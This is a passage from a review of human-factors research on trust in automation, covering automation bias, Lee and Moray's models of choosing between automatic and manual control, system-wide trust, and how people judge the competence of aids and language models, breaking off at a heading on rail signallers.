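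The second experiment, with 88 students, was designed to find out what people had taken in. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the final, wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it, and they had done so in three ways:

- Six had not checked everything they needed.
- Four had opened all the necessary readings but could not correctly report what they showed.
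- One knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, without being able to give a clear reason.

Manzey and colleagues call the second route "looking but not seeing". Three of those four students recalled a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the flow had been much lower. Like the pilots who remembered extra signs of fire, they reported the evidence they would have expected. The questions came within moments of the decision, which left less time for memory to change, but the students could still have seen the correct value and misremembered it.

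Only one student knowingly followed the aid, which supports Skitka's view that people seldom discount evidence they have taken in. Judged by the log alone, however, nearly half of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had monitored perfectly.

The second experiment also changed some students' opinion of the aid. The aid gave half the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and only two of these 44 accepted the wrong one it gave at the end. Nine of the 44 who had not seen the aid fail accepted it. Whether the aid had given five or 20 correct diagnoses beforehand made no significant difference, but with only 11 errors in all, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

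Manzey and colleagues tracked trust and checking in the two groups that worked longest with the aid. In one group, an early failure sharply reduced trust, which recovered slowly over about 20 correct diagnoses but never reached the other group's level. Students who had seen the failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others, and they continued to check this thoroughly as their trust returned. In the other group, trust rose at first but checking did not clearly decline.

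The trainees' trust therefore recovered before their extra checking faded, whereas the extra monitoring by Ebinger and colleagues' drivers faded before their trust recovered. This difference may arise because checking a diagnosis is a fixed procedure that trainees can turn into a habit, while watching the road constantly competes with watching a video.

Students also checked less thoroughly when checking took more effort. In the first experiment, they opened 97.6% of the necessary readings when two were enough to verify a diagnosis, but completed 91.1% of the necessary steps when they also had to intervene in the system to test it. Students whose aid did the most for them skipped the most steps on these difficult checks, although all three versions of the aid gave the same diagnoses.

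### Whether "over-reliance" is the right name

People often call errors like these "over-reliance", which suggests that the operator overestimates the machine. Alberdi and colleagues object that this explanation may be wrong, and that the term therefore encourages the wrong remedy. A designer who blames over-reliance will probably prescribe training, which won't help an operator who runs out of time because the tool produces too many false alarms.

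They describe several ways omission errors can arise, some of which do not require trust in the tool. People may give up responsibility simply because a tool is there, much as they do when they share a job with someone else. They may also rely on a tool they distrust when a case is very uncertain and they have no better guide. Alberdi and colleagues found evidence of this in readers' decisions about cancers that were hard to detect on mammograms.

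Some reliance is also rational, even when it leads to an error. If a tool marks nearly all cancers, the absence of a mark is evidence that an area is healthy, and a reader with many images to examine may sensibly search that area less closely. That reader will sometimes miss a cancer the tool missed, but may find more cancers overall.

The right remedy depends on why readers are missing cancers. If they are searching less, a designer could make them record a provisional decision before they see the computer's marks. This extra step would make matters worse if the cause were time pressure, and it would not help readers who become less willing to recall a patient without the computer's support. Alberdi and colleagues add that a tool can reduce risk for the average patient while increasing it for patients of a particular age or ethnic group.

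It is also hard to decide which errors count as automation bias. In a study BrainFacts describes, AI raised the accuracy of 40 clinicians reading knee scans from 87.2% to 96.4%, and the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes, or less than 2% of all readings, to automation bias. To show that the AI caused a particular mistake, researchers would need to know what the clinician would have decided without it. Even in the Berlin experiment, one of the 14 students without an aid got the critical fault wrong.

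Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish two explanations of the bias, mental shortcuts and overtrust. If overtrust is the cause, correcting people's opinion of an aid should reduce their errors. If people follow the aid because that is easiest, they may keep following it even after their opinion of it falls. Mosier and Skitka's flight experiments don't show which explanation is right, because they didn't vary students' or pilots' opinion of the automation independently of other factors. The early failure in Berlin did reduce errors, but it also showed the students what a wrong diagnosis looked like.

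## Choosing between automatic and manual control

The students in Skitka's flight simulations could ignore their aid but could not switch it off. Many operators can switch off their automation, and whether they do depends on their self-confidence as well as their opinion of the automation.

### Trust weighed against self-confidence

The best-known model of this choice comes from experiments with the simulated pasteurisation plant. In the first, published in 1992, Lee and Moray studied people running two pumps and a heater, each with an automatic and a manual setting. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each of 60 trials, spread over three days. Based on how participants responded to faults, Lee and Moray suggested that operators tend to use the automatic controller when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in controlling the plant by hand, and manual control otherwise.

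They also wanted to know how trust changes over time. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, give the equation:

T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁[P(t) + φ₂P(t−1)] + A₂[F(t) + φ₃F(t−1)] + a(t)

Here T(t) is trust in trial t, P is the plant's performance (its output divided by its input), F records any fault, and a(t) is random variation. The other symbols are weights estimated from the data. Because trust depends partly on its previous value, a fault can keep lowering trust after the plant has returned to normal.

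Lee and Moray's 1994 paper added a model of what operators do. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, list its ingredients as the difference between trust and self-confidence, the operator's previous use of automatic control, and the operator's individual bias. In its simplest form, that gives

U(t) = φU(t−1) + k[T(t) − S(t)] + b + e(t)

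where U(t) is the share of trial t spent in automatic control, S is self-confidence, b is the operator's standing bias for or against automation, and e(t) is random variation.

Suppose an operator's trust is normally 8 and their self-confidence stays at 6. A fault lowers trust by four points, and 60% of the shortfall remains after each later trial. Let φ be 0.6, k be ten percentage points of use per point on the scale, and b be 20 percentage points. (These values are illustrative and do not come from the experiments.) Before the fault, the model predicts steady use of 0.6 × 100 + 10 × 2 + 20 = 100%. In the trial with the fault, use drops to 0.6 × 100 + 10 × (−2) + 20 = 60%.

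| Trial | Trust | Trust minus self-confidence | Time in automatic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 8.0 | 2.0 | 100% |
| Fault | 4.0 | −2.0 | 60% |
| First trial after | 5.6 | −0.4 | 52% |
| Second trial after | 6.6 | 0.6 | 57% |
| Third trial after | 7.1 | 1.1 | 65% |
| Fifth trial after | 7.7 | 1.7 | 81% |

The operator's use of the automation keeps falling for one trial after the fault is gone, even though trust is already recovering. By the second trial after the fault, the operator again trusts the automation more than their own control, but uses it only 57% of the time.

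It is better to read these percentages as averages over many operators, because Gao and Lee report that people seldom divided a trial between the two kinds of control. They usually ran it all automatically or all by hand. An S-shaped curve therefore describes the choice better than a straight line. In Gao and Lee's simulations, the chance of using automatic control was

100 ÷ (1 + e^(−5.13(x + 0.09))) per cent

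where x is trust minus self-confidence, on a scale where 1 stands for full capability. At x = −0.3 the chance is 25%, and at x = 0.3 it is 88%. When the two are equal it is 61%, because the simulated operators leaned slightly towards automation.

### How much the model explains

In the second experiment of John Lee's 1992 dissertation, the time-series model accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of the plant's three automatic controllers. A third experiment, with different faults, gave similar results. In that experiment, the biases estimated by the model also corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation, which suggests that b measures a real characteristic of the operator.

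These percentages are high for a model of human choices, but they don't come from trust and self-confidence alone. If an operator runs a pump by hand in every trial, the model can predict the next trial from only past use and bias. The published range covers all the terms together, so it doesn't show how much the trust and self-confidence ratings improve the predictions.

Other figures from the same research, the correlations between people's trust in automation and their use of it, are much less impressive. Patton (2023) collects such correlations in a Colorado State University thesis, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*. The three from Lee and Moray's 1992 paper are −0.23, −0.18 and −0.17, each based on 18 people. If anything, the more trusting operators used the automation slightly less.

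Both results can be true because the time-series model follows each operator from trial to trial and allows for personal habits, whereas these correlations compare operators with each other. An operator's use of automation may fall whenever their trust falls, even if they always use it more than a colleague who trusts it more. The model is therefore better suited to predicting when a particular operator will switch than which operators will rely most on automation.

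Participants also gave their ratings at the end of each trial, after choosing how to run the plant. Someone who had just rescued production by hand might well feel more self-confident as a result.

### Slow returns after a fault

Lee's first experiment showed that both brief and continuing faults affected trust over several trials. Gao and Lee add that, in the 1992 work, trust did not fully recover when the automation controlling a pump improved. Some of this delay is reasonable, since one good trial is weak evidence that a fault won't come back, but an operator who stays in manual control may never get better evidence.

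In Gao and Lee's model, an operator's choice between automatic and manual control depends partly on which one they are already using. At each step, the operator updates their beliefs about what the automation and their own manual control can do. Trust and self-confidence then move part of the way towards those beliefs (half of the way in the version fitted to data). The operator switches to manual control only when self-confidence exceeds trust by a set threshold, and switches back only when trust exceeds self-confidence by the same amount. The fitted threshold is 0.27, so if two operators both trusted the automation more than themselves by 0.1, one already in manual control would stay there and one already using the automation would keep using it.

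How operators update their view of the automation's competence depends on what they can see. An air traffic controller who disregards a radar tool can still watch how well it performs, but someone who sorts copies by hand learns nothing about the photocopier's automatic sorter. In Gao and Lee's simulations, operators stopped using both kinds of automation at the same rate when a fault developed, but once the fault had gone, they returned sooner to automation that they could observe without using it.

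Gao and Lee tested the model on an experiment by Katrina See, in which 24 people ran a version of the pasteurisation plant in four-minute trials. Faults affected automatic control in some trials and manual control in others. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in use across four conditions. But they chose some of the model's settings by searching for values that fitted these same data, so the result shows that the model can reproduce the pattern but is a weak test of its predictions.

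See's data also suggest why people can stay in manual control after the reason for it has passed. Their self-confidence rose significantly when they took over by hand during automation faults. In the model, people with more self-confidence need more trust in the automation before they switch back to it. In half of the conditions, operators also heard a continuous sound that varied with the state of the plant, while in the others they heard unrelated noise. With the informative sound, operators' trust matched the automation's capability better, and both their trust and their use of the automation responded to changes with less delay.

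In Victor Riley's experiments in the mid-1990s, which used a different task, however, participants went back to the automation promptly after it recovered from a failure, according to Gao and Lee. They suggest that the results could differ because of whether people could see the automation working while they were in manual control. This explanation is plausible, but Gao and Lee based it on a comparison of experiments that also differed in other ways. A direct test would give two groups the same automation and let only one group see its output during manual control.

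### Keeping manual control when the automation is better

Riley also found that people's self-confidence influenced whether they used the automation, but did not accurately reflect how well they did the task. Their manual accuracy did not correlate with their use of the automation. Patton, who reviews these experiments, cautions that Riley varied many things at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one.

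If people compare their opinion of the automation with their opinion of themselves, an error in either opinion can lead them to the wrong choice. Suppose the automation gets 80% of cases right, and an operator who gets 60% right by hand believes they get 85% right. The operator will keep manual control and make twice as many errors as the automation would. Telling them more about the automation's reliability would not help, because they already know exactly how reliable it is.

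Patton's experiments include several cases of people turning down useful help. In the first, undergraduates matched package barcodes while watching trucks fill with packages. They had three seconds to dispatch each truck once it was full. They could turn on an alert that told them when to dispatch a truck and was right about 86% of the time. Students dispatched only about 60% of trucks on time, yet they turned the alert on in fewer than two thirds of the blocks where they had a choice.

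In the second experiment, held online, 50 people steered a ship around a screen and tried to work out which of the other ships was following or copying their movements. On average, they identified both the ship and its behaviour in 26% of trials without an aid and 43% with an aid that highlighted suspicious ships. When given the choice with 20 other ships on the screen, they still left the aid off 37% of the time. People who had done badly without the aid were no more likely to turn it on (the correlation was 0.007).

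These participants may have had trouble seeing the aid's benefit, because they learned whether each answer was right but not whether they or the aid had been at fault. Thirteen of them did worse with the aid. Patton also cites a 2003 study by de Vries and colleagues in which people planned routes with an optional aid, and those who planned badly by hand were no more likely to use it.

In both of Patton's tasks the automation only gave advice, so operators kept control when they turned it on. Engaging an autopilot means giving up control, and an operator with the same opinions might be more reluctant to do that in a real aircraft. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the percentages to cockpits.

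The first experiment supports a looser form of Lee and Moray's comparison. Self-confidence exceeded trust most among students who never chose the alert and least among those who chose it both times. But self-confidence averaged about 6.4 out of 10 and trust about 5.4, so a strict rule of choosing whichever was higher would have predicted mostly manual work. More than half of the choices were for the alert. People may have wanted it even when they trusted themselves more because it left them in charge and so had little downside.

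Students rated their trust and self-confidence after choosing between automatic and manual control, so the choice may have influenced the ratings. In the ship experiment, where the questions came at the end, the correlation between use of the automation and the gap between trust and self-confidence was 0.27, just short of statistical significance.

Students who did the truck task by hand before they were given the alert chose it more often than those who started with the alert. Their ratings of self-confidence and trust don't explain this difference, because the gap between the two ratings was almost the same in both groups (1.00 and 1.03). Patton suggests that starting by hand made the benefit of the alert easier to notice.

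### Whether a harder task changes the choice

Neither Lee and Moray nor Riley found that people were more likely to hand over to automation when a task got harder, although that effect seems obvious. Patton ran three experiments to try to learn why it didn't appear.

In the truck experiment, Patton varied the difficulty of matching the barcodes. Matching accuracy fell from 93% to 81% in the harder version, and students dispatched fewer trucks on time. Yet neither their use of the alert nor their confidence in dispatching trucks by hand changed significantly. Lee and Moray's model would predict this, since students would have no new reason to want the alert if they felt no less able to dispatch trucks by hand.

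The ship experiments varied the difficulty of the task that the aid helped with. In the first experiment, people used the aid 52% of the time with five ships and 63% with 20. That difference was statistically significant, but the overall test across all four numbers of ships was not, so this is weak evidence that people used the aid more when the task was harder. The aid was also less accurate on the harder trials. By the end of a trial, it was highlighting the right ship 89% of the time with five ships and 62% with 20.

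The third experiment had a wider range of difficulty, and 86 people rated their trust and self-confidence at each level. Both ratings in the table are on a five-point scale.

| | 2 ships | 15 ships | 28 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 74% | 56% | 49% |
| Trust in the aid | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Self-confidence | 3.3 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Use of the aid | 45% | 78% | 83% |

Between two and 15 ships, use of the aid rose by 33 percentage points. Trust in the aid hardly changed, but people's confidence in themselves fell. Between 15 and 28 ships, self-confidence fell only a little more and use did not rise significantly.

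Self-confidence was only part of the explanation. When Patton included both self-confidence and the number of ships in a regression, each predicted use. People's ratings of the task's difficulty did not predict use once the other measures were in the model. Perhaps people respond to a crowded screen without first concluding that they are doing badly. The gap between trust and self-confidence had a correlation of 0.32 with use, so it explained about 10% of the variation. This is far less than Lee's 60.9% to 86.5%, but Patton's correlation did not include past use or individual bias.

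Patton also tried to change how hard 15 ships seemed without changing the task, by starting some people with two ships and others with 28. Both groups rated 15 ships about equally difficult, so the experiment could not separate perceived difficulty from actual difficulty.

### Seventeen Army aviators

In a US Army study, aviators' opinions of the automation made no detectable difference to their use of it. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) tested 17 aviators with an average of about 2,200 flight hours. They used a version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery with a communications task alongside the usual tracking, fuel management and gauge monitoring.

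The aviators could hand any of the four tasks to automation whenever they liked, which Ranes and colleagues call delegation. If performance on a task fell below a threshold, they saw a prompt suggesting that they turn the automation on, and accepting it counted as compliance. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes, two with 70% reliable automation and two with 90% reliable automation. Before the trials, they rated their general inclination to trust automation, and after each trial they rated their trust in this system.

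Neither rating predicted delegation, compliance or how long the automation was on. Aviators also used the 70% and 90% automation at similar rates. However, delegation varied greatly by task. Over the 68 trials, aviators delegated fuel management in 59 and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and gauge monitoring in 24. Fuel management and tracking need continual adjustment, so automating them frees more of a person's time.

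Workload predicted whether aviators accepted prompts. Their average workload rating was 20.8 when they accepted a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. Whether they accepted did not depend on the type of task. They also tended to keep the automation on longer when they had turned it on without a prompt.

With 17 aviators, the study could easily have missed an effect of trust. If each aviator contributes one trust score and one figure for use, a correlation of zero has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.48 to 0.48. That range includes the 0.32 that Patton found for the gap between trust and self-confidence. In Patton's review of earlier studies, the average correlation between trust and use was only 0.15, which would usually take about 350 people to detect. The repeated trials add some information but don't increase the number of aviators.

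The null result for reliability has a different weakness, because aviators spent only about ten minutes with each reliability level. If the automation had ten chances to succeed or fail on a task in one trial, 70% reliable automation would fail at most once in about 15% of trials, and so look at least as good as 90% reliable automation usually does. An aviator handling four tasks at once would also miss some of the failures. Ranes and colleagues do not report whether trust ratings differed between the two levels, so we can't tell whether the aviators disregarded the difference in reliability or never noticed it.

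Another explanation they offer is that both levels were good enough to be worth using. This fits the finding that task scores rose by about one point for every ten-percentage-point increase in the use of automation. Other studies of optional automation disagree. Patton cites several experiments by Chavaillaz and Sauer in which reliability did not affect the level of automation people chose, but de Vries and colleagues found that people used a route planner more when it was more reliable.

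The study also did not test Lee and Moray's model, because it did not measure self-confidence. An aviator who trusts the automation moderately may delegate tracking and keep the radio because they feel more confident handling the radio than tracking. A single trust score for the whole system could not predict that choice, even in a much larger sample. Asking about trust and self-confidence separately for each of the four tasks would have better tested whether the ratings predict which tasks aviators delegate.

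### When workload outweighs opinion

Parasuraman and Riley list trust, workload and risk as influences on the use of automation, but warn that these factors interact and that large differences between people make use hard to predict. One reason is that how much a given workload matters depends on what the operator would otherwise do with the task.

Suppose an operator thinks the automation keeps a fuel tank within its limits 80% of the time. The operator could manage 90% by hand with nothing else to do, but only 60% while also tracking a target. The operator can then sensibly use manual control in quiet periods and automation in busy ones without changing their opinion of the automation. A researcher who asked only about general self-confidence would record 90% throughout and might conclude that workload had overridden the operator's judgement. If the researcher instead asked about the operator's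 current ability during a busy period, the operator would say 60%, and the choice of automation would fit Lee and Moray's model.

So workload is most likely to outweigh an operator's opinion of the machine when they can no longer do the job adequately by hand and know it. The prompts in the Army study appeared when performance had slipped, so they probably helped aviators recognize that their manual control was no longer adequate. Without such a signal, people may not notice that they need help, as Patton's students apparently did not when the barcodes became harder. The less confident participants in Prinzel's experiment, most of whom handed over tracking under high workload, may have needed less persuading that they needed help.

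Operators may not feel less busy when they hand a task to automation. The aviators' workload ratings were no lower when they used more automation. Ranes and colleagues think the aviators may have kept monitoring it, though their report does not include the eye-tracking data that could show this.

Other experiments suggest that people monitor automation less when they are busy, regardless of how much they trust it. Patton describes one by Zhang and Yang in which people with a heavier task load spent less time looking at the automated task, though their trust and reliance did not change. In another, by Karpinsky and colleagues, people looked at the automated task less as their workload rose, even though their trust in the automation fell. Patton found too few such studies to estimate the size of the effect.

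## Judging competence on easy, hard and unfamiliar tasks

An operator may have one opinion of a machine as a whole or a separate opinion of each job it does. Lee and See say that trust of the second kind has specificity. A captain might trust an autopilot to hold altitude but not to land in a crosswind, and might trust it less to hold altitude once ice starts to form.

### How far distrust spreads

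In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray report that when operators of the simulated dairy came to distrust one function of an automatic component, they also trusted another function of that component less. Their distrust did not spread to an independent automatic component in the same plant, or to other systems. So operators seemed to judge each component as a whole.

According to Jieun Lee, the original study had only six operators, so it could easily have missed some spread to the independent component. Her replications can't settle this because she collected ratings of the pump but not of the plant's automatic valve.

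They do test whether distrust spreads between the pump's two functions, delivering milk at the requested rate and displaying that rate. In her experiment with engineering students, ten of whom provided usable data, random errors in the display lowered trust in the pump's control from 80.8 to 69.0 out of 100. There was much weaker evidence that errors in control lowered trust in the display. Her earlier experiment, with usable data from nine participants, found no clear effect on either rating.

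An operator who distrusts the display may be right to distrust the control too. When the displayed rate jumps about, the operator can't tell whether the pump or the display is at fault. Even an operator who knows the display is wrong has lost the main evidence that the pump is working.

In *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), Keller and Rice tested whether an unreliable aid reduces trust in other aids. According to *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016), participants flew a simulated uncrewed aircraft while checking two gauges for faults with help from automatic aids that were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable. An unreliable aid reduced participants' trust in a reliable one. Keller and Rice call this system-wide trust, as opposed to component-specific trust, in which an aid's errors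 affect people's opinion of that aid only.

The unreliable aid made up half of the system in this experiment, so later experiments added more gauges. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) used four gauges and aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved participants' overall performance, but how often they agreed with the aids still showed largely system-wide trust. Rice and colleagues describe another experiment with eight gauges, in which only one aid was ever unreliable. Distrust still spread to the other aids, more so when the unreliable aid gave false alarms than when it missed faults.

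Suppose one aid is right 70% of the time and the others are perfect. An operator who pooled them would credit each with their average accuracy, overrating the faulty aid and underrating the others.

| Number of aids | Average reliability | Each perfect aid underrated by | Faulty aid overrated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 15 points | 15 points |
| 4 | 92.5% | 7.5 points | 22.5 points |
| 8 | 96.25% | 3.75 points | 26.25 points |

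Research on system-wide trust has mostly focused on the third column, because people who distrust good aids waste time checking them. The last column is more serious for monitoring, because as the system grows, an operator who pools trust across aids becomes less suspicious of the one aid that needs watching.

Real operators probably fall between judging all their aids together and judging each one separately. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, describe an experiment by Walliser and colleagues that gave people feedback on each component's performance. The feedback stopped them from trusting every component equally, but one unreliable component still lowered their trust in the rest. In another experiment by Kluck and colleagues, people worked with four uncrewed aircraft that either looked alike or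 differed in colour, size and wing shape. Trust was system-wide in both conditions.

### Imagined failures

Distrust can also spread between devices with nothing obvious in common. Rice and colleagues asked 94 Americans to imagine a four-hour flight. In one version, the oxygen masks dropped by mistake and the pilot explained that the automation had failed. Participants then rated their trust in the automation behind the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the seat video screen. In a similar survey, 120 people imagined driving a rental car whose low-fuel light came on when the tank was nearly full.

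Rice and colleagues report that people who imagined one device failing trusted both that device and the others less. However, their main statistical tests include the failed device, so those tests alone don't show how far trust in the others fell.

How negatively people felt when automated devices fail was the only personal characteristic examined that predicted the loss of trust. It accounted for 21% of the variation in lost trust in the other devices on the aircraft and 18% for those in the car. But participants rated these feelings after reading about a failure and rating the devices, so their trust ratings may have influenced how they rated their feelings.

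A passenger who trusts the flaps less after an oxygen mask fails may be reasoning that an airline that neglected maintenance on one system may have neglected it on others. The participants knew nothing else about the aircraft, whereas a pilot who had flown it for years would have separate evidence about the flaps.

### Four rooms and one or four voices

Lopez and colleagues tried to get people to judge each part of a system separately by giving each part its own voice. They had 82 students use a simulated smart-home app to set the lights in four rooms. For each room, the students could move a slider themselves or leave the task to a voice assistant, which then announced whether it had succeeded. Half of the students had one assistant for all four rooms, while the rest had a different assistant for each room, with its own name and voice.

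All the assistants worked perfectly for the first 12 trials. In the next 48, the living room lights went wrong 40% of the time, while the automation in the other rooms still worked perfectly. Students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 after each stage.

| | Before the errors | After the errors |
|---|---|---|
| One voice: living room | 47 | 21 |
| One voice: average of the other rooms | 46 | 65 |
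| Four voices: living room | 45 | 24 |
| Four voices: average of the other rooms | 45 | 42 |

With four voices, trust fell in the living room and showed only a small, statistically non-significant drop elsewhere, as Lopez and colleagues had hoped. With one voice, trust in the other three rooms rose. The researchers still call this system-wide trust, because opinions of reliable parts changed when a different part failed.

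That label is hard to accept if the question is whether people can tell the good parts of a system from the bad ones. After the errors, students who heard one voice trusted the perfectly reliable rooms 44 points more than the living room, while those who heard four voices trusted them 18 points more. The one-voice students had more specific opinions, and their ratings of those rooms were more accurate. Hearing the same assistant fail in one room and succeed in three others may have made the contrast clearer. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that these students may instead have been learning how good the other rooms were.

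The students left each room to the assistant in only about a third of the first 12 trials, so they heard about four results per room before their first rating. This could be why they gave perfect automation less than 50 out of 100. Across both groups, they later used the living room assistant less and the others more, and the number of voices did not significantly affect this change. The experiment shows little about checking, because students hardly ever adjusted a light after giving the job to an assistant.

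Lopez and colleagues suggest two reasons why earlier experiments disagree. Most of the experiments that found system-wide trust kept people busy by imposing time limits, a difficult task or a second task. Someone with no time to judge each component separately may rely on one opinion of the whole system. They also point out that only three experiments in this line of research ran over several days, and all three found evidence of component-specific trust. Two of these were Lee and Moray's dairy experiments, in which one automatic subsystem failed and operators went on trusting the others. If people learn to distinguish between components as they gain experience, hour-long laboratory experiments will underestimate how well operators do so at work. Nobody has tested this directly by following the same people as they gain experience.

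### Errors on easy and hard tasks

An aid can also be better at some cases than others. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had people look for targets with the help of an imperfect aid. In one experiment, the aid missed targets either on trials that people find easy or on trials they find difficult. In another, it erred either on difficult trials alone or on both kinds, and the errors on easy trials were misses for some participants and false alarms for others.

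People who had seen the aid make errors on easy trials trusted it less on the difficult trials and disagreed with it more. They also performed worse overall than people whose aid erred only on difficult trials. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

This reaction led people to disregard the aid's answers on difficult trials, where its help was most useful. On easy trials, people can see the target without assistance, so a wrong answer from the aid does little harm.

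Part of the effect may come from errors on easy tasks being easier to notice. If nobody reveals the correct answer, a person who can't find a hidden target won't know that the aid missed it too. An aid that makes errors on easy tasks would then seem less accurate than one that makes the same number on hard tasks.

But people also seem to judge competence by the kind of error. A teacher can reasonably conclude that a student who can't add two-digit numbers can't do calculus, because people learn mathematics in roughly the same order and find the same parts hard. Different tasks may be hard for a machine. An image-recognition program might detect a faint tumour but miss a large one because its training images included few that size.

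Suppose an operator thinks an aid is equally likely to be good or poor. The operator expects a good aid to get 90% of hard cases right and a poor one 60%. On easy cases, the operator expects a good aid to be wrong 1% of the time and a poor one 20%, as might be true of human assistants. Then the operator sees the aid get an easy case wrong. A poor aid is 20 times as likely to make this error, so the chance that the aid is good falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 21. The operator now expects it to get about 61% of hard cases right, down from 75%.

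If good and poor aids of this kind make errors on easy cases equally often, the operator can't tell from the mistake which one they have, and should have kept the expected accuracy on hard cases at 75%. The operator's arithmetic was correct, but they wrongly assumed that the cases people find easy are also easy for the machine.

Failure on an easy task sometimes does predict failure on harder ones. If the aid failed on an easy image because its camera was dirty, it will probably do even worse on a hard one. Operators can tell whether an easy error matters for other tasks if they know why it happened, but otherwise they have to guess.

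The same reasoning can make people too trusting. Someone who sees a machine solve a problem that most experts couldn't may assume that it can handle any simpler one. This is risky when a task is simple for people but unusual for the machine. Any driver understands a police officer who waves traffic through a red light, but an automated car may have encountered few such officers. Its skill at manoeuvres that people find difficult is weak evidence that it will respond correctly to the officer.

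### Generalising about language models

Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, make this problem worse because they can attempt almost any question. Users see a few answers and have to guess which other questions the model can answer correctly. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses. They use the term "human generalisation function" for the way people go from seeing what a model got right or wrong to expecting where else it will succeed.

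Vafa and colleagues collected about 19,000 examples of people generalising in this way, across 79 tasks from two standard collections of test questions. The judgements were consistent enough for software to predict them from the questions. The researchers then compared these judgements with how real models performed. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people would choose to give them.

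A better model can do worse on the questions a user leaves to it. Suppose a user thinks 60 out of 100 questions are safe to leave to a model. A weak model gets 30 of the 100 wrong, but 28 of these are among the 40 questions the user doesn't trust it with, so only two are among the 60. A strong model gets only ten wrong, but these are spread evenly, so six are among the 60.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
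|---|---|---|
| Errors in all 100 questions | 30 | 10 |
| Errors in the 60 questions that look safe | 2 | 6 |
| Error rate where the user relies on the model | 3.3% | 10% |

The strong model makes a third as many errors overall but three times as many on questions where nobody expects them. If users check only the other 40 questions, they will miss more errors with the strong model. To prevent this, a developer could make the model's failures easier to predict, or users could learn where this model tends to fail.

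The models in the study are now several generations old, so the ranking may not hold for current ones. The way people generalise has probably changed more slowly, although people who use these models every day may have learned some of their peculiarities. The study also concerns expectations and the choices that would follow from them, but does not measure how carefully people check an answer.

### Showing the machine's confidence in each case

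Designers can have a machine display its confidence in each case, so that operators don't have to work out where it is weak. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this with an aid that helped pilots detect and handle ice on their aircraft. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots flew approaches in a moving simulator. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other also saw continual updates on its confidence.

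Pilots with the updated information had fewer stalls caused by ice, were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and estimated the aid's accuracy better. This is good evidence that case-by-case information can improve both calibration and flying. But the reversals don't show that the pilots looked for independent signs of ice more often when the aid's confidence was low, or less often when it was high.

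Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, used a simpler task that allows a closer look at how people use such a display. Forty-one students looked at simulated radar images for one second each and decided whether they contained a hidden target. On most trials, an aid then displayed 75%, 50% or 25% confidence that a target was present. Each figure exactly matched the percentage of images with that rating that contained a target.

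With clear images, students reported a target in 77% of cases when the aid was 75% confident, 52% when it was 50% confident and 34% when it was 25% confident. They evidently adjusted to the displayed number, but they also made more false alarms as the aid's confidence rose. When a clear image contained no target, they reported one 63% of the time if the aid was 75% confident and 36% of the time without the aid. Spain and Bliss compare this to automation bias.

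However, more false alarms do not necessarily mean that the students relied on the display too much. If three images in four contain a target, an observer who is unsure should usually report one, which leads to more false alarms but fewer misses. The averages imply that students got about 70% of the clear images right when the aid was 75% confident. They would have got 75% right by reporting a target every time. They would also have done better at 25% confidence by never reporting one, so by this measure they relied on the display too little.

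Their answers look more like probability matching, a common habit of choosing an option about as often as it is correct instead of always choosing the likelier one. People may therefore understand an accurate number on a display and still act on it badly.

The aid's reputation also influenced students' decisions when they could see little for themselves. Spain and Bliss told some students that the aid was an advanced system with superior test scores and others that the same aid was obsolete. With clear images, this made no significant difference. With poor images and the aid showing 75% confidence, students who thought it was advanced reported a target in 85% of cases, compared with 74% for those who thought it was obsolete.

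These students could not check the aid, because the image disappeared before the advice arrived. The experiment therefore measures agreement and, like the icing study, leaves open whether confidence displays direct people's monitoring to uncertain cases. A better test would hide the raw readings until the participant opened them, as Manzey and colleagues did with their simulated life-support system, and vary the confidence shown with each diagnosis. If the display worked as intended, people would open more readings when confidence was low and fewer when it was high. The reduction at high confidence matters as much as the increase at low confidence, because without it the display would only add to people's work.

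A display could also help more if its numbers separated the cases worth checking from the rest. The automation described earlier gets 0.5% of routine jobs and 20% of unusual ones wrong, but is right about 99% of the time overall. A display that showed 99% confidence on every job would be well calibrated but useless for deciding which jobs to check.

Designers need to test a confidence display separately on unusual cases, because it may be overconfident on them. An operator who has learned to check only when confidence is low would then skip the checks that matter most. This could make monitoring worse than if the operator had only a general warning about unfamiliar conditions.

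## Rail signallers and pilots at work

Many British rail signallers have worked for years with Automatic Route Setting (ARS), a system dating from about 1989 that sets routes for timetabled trains. Unlike most participants in laboratory experiments, who are new to the automation they supervise, these signallers have had time to learn what it does badly. Nora Balfe spent three years at Network Rail, the company that runs Britain's rail infrastructure, studying how signallers use ARS.

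### How signallers work with Automatic Route Setting

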